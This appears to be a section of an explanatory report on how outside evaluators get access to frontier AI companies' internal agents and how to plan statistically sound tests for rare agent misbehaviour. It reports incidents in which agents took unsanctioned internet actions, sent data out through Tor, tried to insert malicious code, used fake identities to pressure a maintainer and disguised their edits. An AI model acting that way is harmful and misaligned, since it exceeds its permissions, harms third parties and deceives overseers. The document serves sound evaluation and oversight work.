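METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that companies use internally, which outsiders normally can't test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and negotiated which non-public details it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

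METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. Tests of released models alone could not have supported a claim about internal models.

METR also says the terms weakened the report, because any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the disclosure of its information. If ten companies joined such an exercise, evaluators found serious problems at four, and two of those four left, the public report would show problems at two of eight companies (25%) instead of four of ten (40%).

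Companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The lack of a ranking therefore doesn't show that the four companies were equally safe.

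### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had a narrower subject, so it is easier to compare the access it had with the access it needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports what METR wanted for such investigations before this one took place.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
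| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most of them missing some activity |
| Staff interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
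| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues could therefore describe what the agents did and wrote, but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

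The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and after each visit they substantially revised and expanded their report. This supports Charnock and colleagues' argument about time, because after two days the investigators would have had only the first, smaller set of transcripts.

The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's statements for some facts. OpenAI stated, for example, that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, and that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems to check.

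OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the high-level scope and terms. One passage it removed explained how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to run the model that analysed the transcripts.

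### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

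Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 because it included internal data on unreleased models. The difference is modest, since METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the published figure. But the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed.

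Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk that METR was studying. It also makes the case for redaction strongest for the evidence that explains the speed-up most precisely.

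METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to a German translation of its redaction statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This reliance matters because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

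### From a promise of employee-like access to actual terms

In September 2026, while METR was still working on this report, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, private conversations with staff, and editorial control. They also said companies should be able to redact only temporarily, and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and customers' privacy.

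Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are more favourable to METR than those of the eleven-week exercise, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

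Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. It is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in this tier.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
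- The third, which METR has, combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

These tiers don't match Charnock and colleagues' levels. Because architecture is excluded, even METR probably doesn't have complete white-box access, but it has more contact with staff and internal systems than Level 3 requires.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes their limits. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce is limited to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will have "deep access",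 but its announcement doesn't define the term. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though most of the restrictions the article lists come from the announcements themselves.

Limits on whom evaluators can talk to may matter as much as limits on data. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

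Writing at the end of November in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI's terms did not meet Altman's promise. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to what the two companies promised. Neither programme has yet led to a published assessment, so nobody knows how the redaction rules will work when an evaluator finds something damaging.

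### Independence without a right of access

Both companies choose who evaluates them and on what terms. An evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. METR says its need for good relationships affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. It relies on donations, while AI companies supply access and computing credits, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

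METR has still criticised its partners. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. This doesn't imply that the risk was high, because METR was judging the quality of the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of its report.

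Anthropic gave METR deeper access after this review, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But we can't tell from one case how other companies would react, or how many evaluators soften their findings before sharing them. The signatories of the September letter therefore want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when a company dislikes the results.

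Publicity offers weaker protection. METR's spring exercise let companies withdraw without anyone knowing they had taken part, but Anthropic and OpenAI have now publicly named their embedded evaluators. Outsiders would know to ask why if METR's team left Anthropic early or Apollo's four months at OpenAI ended without a report.

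## How can an evaluation be planned so that the behaviour in question is detectable?

Outside evaluators with a few weeks of access can't easily go back for a record they forgot to request, so before the first run they have to decide which behaviour they are looking for, which records would show it, and how many runs they need. In the invented spreadsheet task used earlier, for example, the question could be how often the agent changes data it was told not to touch.

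### A plan from question to report

The evaluator wants to estimate a rate, which missed cases and false alarms would both distort. They start with the coding manual's rule on unrequested edits and extend it to changes in any other file. They call any such change a breach, count the runs that contain one, and note how many cells the agent changed in each of those runs.

The agent needs an opportunity to break the rule, and preferably a reason. The evaluator gives it write access to the whole folder and puts an obvious misspelling in a customer's name on half of the Invoices sheets. An agent that tends to fix errors will then have a reason to correct the name.

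Next, the evaluator lists the forms a breach could take and the record that would show each one.

| Form of the breach | Record that shows it |
|---|---|
| The change is still there at the end | Copies of the folder from before and after the run |
| The agent makes a change and undoes it | A copy saved after every write |
| The agent makes the change through a script | The same copies, since the log of the cell-writing tool would omit it |
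| The instruction had dropped out of the model's context before the change | The exact text the model received at each step |

The harness stores these copies where the agent can't alter them. A program compares each copy with the one before and flags any run with a difference outside C7. Some differences will be harmless recalculations, so people make the final decision about each flagged run.

To test the program, the evaluator writes a script that commits 100 known breaches, covering every form in the table, and completes another 100 runs without any. The evaluator also does 20 pilot runs with the real agent to find cases that the definition doesn't settle. The pilot runs don't count towards the result, because the evaluator has used them to adjust the rules.

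The evaluator then collects 300 new runs. Two coders independently label every flagged run, a random sample of unflagged ones, and some of the planted breaches, all in random order. They receive the instructions, the copies and the tool log, but don't see the program's verdict, the task score, the model's name or the result the evaluator expects. The evaluator also withholds the agent's closing message, since it might persuade them that nothing went wrong. The evaluator calculates the coders' agreement before they discuss any disputes.

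Suppose the coders confirm breaches in 9 of the 300 runs. The evaluator reports a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and separate rates for workbooks with and without the misspelling. The evaluator also reports how many planted breaches the program detected, how often the coders agreed, and how many runs had missing records. The report includes the model version, scaffold and instructions, because the rate may not hold for others.

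### How many runs are enough?

Let p be the share of runs that contain a breach and s the detector's sensitivity, the share of those runs that it flags. The chance of detecting a breach in any one run is ps. If the runs are independent, the chance of detecting at least one in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If a breach occurs in 1% of runs and the detector catches every breach, 300 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the detector catches only a fifth of the breaches, the chance falls to 45%. The table shows how many runs an evaluator needs for a 95% chance.

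| True rate of breaches | s = 1 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 14,978 |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the number of runs, so improving the detector is often cheaper than running the agent more often.

A small sample can easily miss serious behaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

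Suppose someone had read 10 of the 122 runs, chosen at random, and recognised every unsanctioned action in them. The formula gives a (1 − 10/122)¹⁰ chance, or about 43%, that they would have missed all ten runs containing such an action. The exact figure is 41%, because the reader would not read the same run twice. They would have had to read 31 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

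The rate also differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Someone who read ten random Sol runs would have had a 71% chance of missing that one. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, about nine each. But a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of nine clean runs, so these models have not been shown to be safer.

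The formula's assumption of independence doesn't hold here either, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI therefore says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

The first warning came from network traffic, not from scores or transcripts. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then searched all the runs with automatic scanners and read them for confirmation. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a copy of the project page from the end of the run could have been misleading. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

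### What can an evaluator conclude from zero findings?

If an evaluator finds no breaches in n runs, the true rate may still be above zero. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3/n. It comes from asking which rate would produce n clean runs only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 runs without the behaviour, the rate is probably below 1%.

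This assumes that the detector would have caught every breach. With an imperfect one, the limit is about

p ≈ 3 / (ns)

If s is 0.2, the same 300 runs are compatible with a rate of up to 5%. If the detector can't recognise breaches made through a script, s is zero for those breaches, and more runs won't reveal them.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from systems that handle transactions for customers. The language-model judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of error, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity, they can learn something from a flag rate near zero, since even a weak detector would probably flag something if breaches were very common. The paper's conclusion that such a flag rate gives no information about the true rate is therefore too strong in that case. But the figure of one fifth can't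 simply go into the formula, because the paper measured sensitivity by pattern, whereas the flag rate counts individual turns. A judge might always miss a rare pattern and always catch a common one.

The rule of three applies to planted examples too. A detector that catches all 20 planted breaches could still miss about 14% of similar ones.

### Correcting the count from an imperfect detector

The plan above relies on copies of the workbook. Suppose the evaluator also has 1,000 transcripts from last year, but nobody kept the workbooks. A language model reads the transcripts and flags 60 of them. In tests, the model caught 60 of 100 planted breaches, so its sensitivity is 0.6. It left 95% of clean transcripts unflagged, so its specificity is 0.95.

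The flagged rate of 6% mixes real breaches with false alarms. If r is the true rate,

flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for r, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. For the 1,000 transcripts,

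true rate = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8%

About 18 of the 1,000 transcripts contain a breach. The detector catches 11 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 982, for a total of 60 flags. A reported breach rate of 6% would be more than three times the true rate.

However, the estimate assumes that the agent's real breaches are split equally between the cell-writing tool and scripts, as the planted ones were. The detector caught 48 of the 50 planted breaches that involved the tool but only 12 of the 50 that involved a script, an overall sensitivity of 0.6. If all the real breaches involve scripts, the sensitivity is 0.24. The table shows how the corrected rate changes with both quantities.

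| Specificity | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 0.6 | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | −1.9% | −5.9% |
| 0.94 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.96 | 3.6% | 10.0% |

The correction formula produces an impossible negative rate whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the detector is little better than chance. The correction also can't raise an estimate based on zero flags. With a specificity of 1, it returns zero whatever the sensitivity is.

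If the evaluator measured specificity on 200 clean transcripts, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which is more than the whole range in the table. An honest report should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that judges whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. The classifier's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The researchers simulated new values for both 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of papers, and took the confidence interval from the spread of corrected rates. They also assumed that the classifier was equally accurate on pairs of human reviewers, which their test set didn't include, and they call this assumption plausible but untested. An evaluator who relies on planted breaches similarly assumes that detection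 is equally accurate on real ones.

Reading some of the transcripts can give an estimate that doesn't depend on how closely the planted breaches resemble real ones. Suppose coders read all 60 flagged transcripts and find 11 breaches, then read a random 200 of the 940 unflagged ones and find two. Two in 200 suggests about nine among the 940, for a total of about 20, or 2%. Allowing for chance in the random sample, the total could be anywhere from the 13 they found to about 45, or 1.3% to 4.5%. This takes 260 readings, and the estimate still depends on the coders recognising breaches. They also can't find a breach that the transcript doesn't show.

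*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also discusses PPI++, which starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the detector flags items in the full set than in the sample. A weighting factor, chosen to reduce the variance, controls the size of the adjustment.

### What published guidance recommends

Three documents from 2026 offer general rules for this kind of planning. Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for analysing agents' logs. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for any AI evaluation. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators.

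| | Four principles | PREP-Eval | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | Choose what the analysis should establish | Define goals, methods and analysis, and register the plan | Define what the test measures, and set data aside for the final result |
| Records | Confirm that no significant part of the run is missing | Check the quality of the data and the planned sampling | Keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, with versions and settings |
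| Automatic detectors | Validate against human labels on new examples | Develop and pilot filters and classifiers | Validate against human labels on a representative sample |
| Report | Compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs | Quantify uncertainty and explain departures from the plan | Give standard errors or intervals |

All three tell evaluators to settle the purpose first, check their instruments and report uncertainty. They differ most on preregistration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before collecting data. Carro and colleagues put this at the end of their third phase and allow the plan to be public or private. Evaluators may depart from the plan but must explain why in the final report.

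Preregistration is particularly useful when the evaluator would prefer a certain result. A developer testing its own agent might try three detectors that flag 6%, 3% and 1% of runs, then report only the last. A registered plan would make that choice visible. It would not improve the detector, though, and an evaluator can follow a plan that uses a detector with a sensitivity of only 0.2.

Kirgis and colleagues' approach seems to conflict with this, because they develop their definitions by reading transcripts. Evaluators can do both if they keep the runs separate, as in the plan above, which uses the 20 pilot runs to shape the rules and the 300 new ones for the result. The network also recommends separate sets and suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 400 runs, that would leave 80 to 120 for the final count, and even with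 a perfect detector, finding no breaches in those would rule out only rates above about 2.5–4%. Evaluators looking for rare behaviour should therefore reserve most of their runs for the final count.

Critics of preregistration object that it takes too much work and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that planning takes less work than discovering a missing measurement after expensive data collection, and that evaluators can explore as long as they say so. They accept that their protocol may be counterproductive when time is very short, as it often is for outside evaluators. Evaluators can address this by preparing before access begins. The network's document covers preregistration only in its glossary, which describes teams reviewing and approving their experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model.

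The guidance is weaker on observation. The network's document excludes agents, tendencies and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't fully cover the question in the worked plan. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to addressing observation with their rule about missing parts of a run, but they have no principle that evaluators should match each form of a behaviour to a record that would show it. They withheld the pass-or-fail result from the judges in their own case study, but their principles don't mention this kind of masking. Neither document explains how to interpret a count of zero when a detector misses cases.

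Kirgis and colleagues' advice on validation can also go wrong when a behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1.8%, a representative sample of 100 transcripts contains about two breaches, far too few to measure sensitivity. They suggest sampling equally from each class instead, which for the 1,000 transcripts could mean 50 flagged and 50 unflagged. The flagged half would contain about nine breaches and the unflagged half usually none, so the detector would appear to catch nearly all breaches when it catches only 60%. To correct this, the evaluator has to count each unflagged transcript as about 19 transcripts and each flagged one as 1.2. Even then, 50 unflagged transcripts are usually too few to include any of the breaches the detector missed.

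Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to review transcripts that the detector didn't flag, and to use synthetic examples when real ones are scarce. They don't know how large a validation set should be, but used 25% of the data in their own example.

There is little direct evidence that any of this guidance improves evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues' analysis of τ-bench shows that reading logs can uncover serious faults, but they didn't compare their principles with less formal reading. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to five finished studies and one hypothetical one, which shows that it fits different projects but not that it changes their results. They also cite research from other sciences in which preregistration tended to reduce false positives. For a safety test, false negatives are often the greater danger, and a registered plan reduces those only if it includes a sensitive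 detector and enough runs. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. A fairly simple direct test would be to give several teams the same runs with planted breaches, have half of the teams follow a protocol, and compare how many breaches each team finds.
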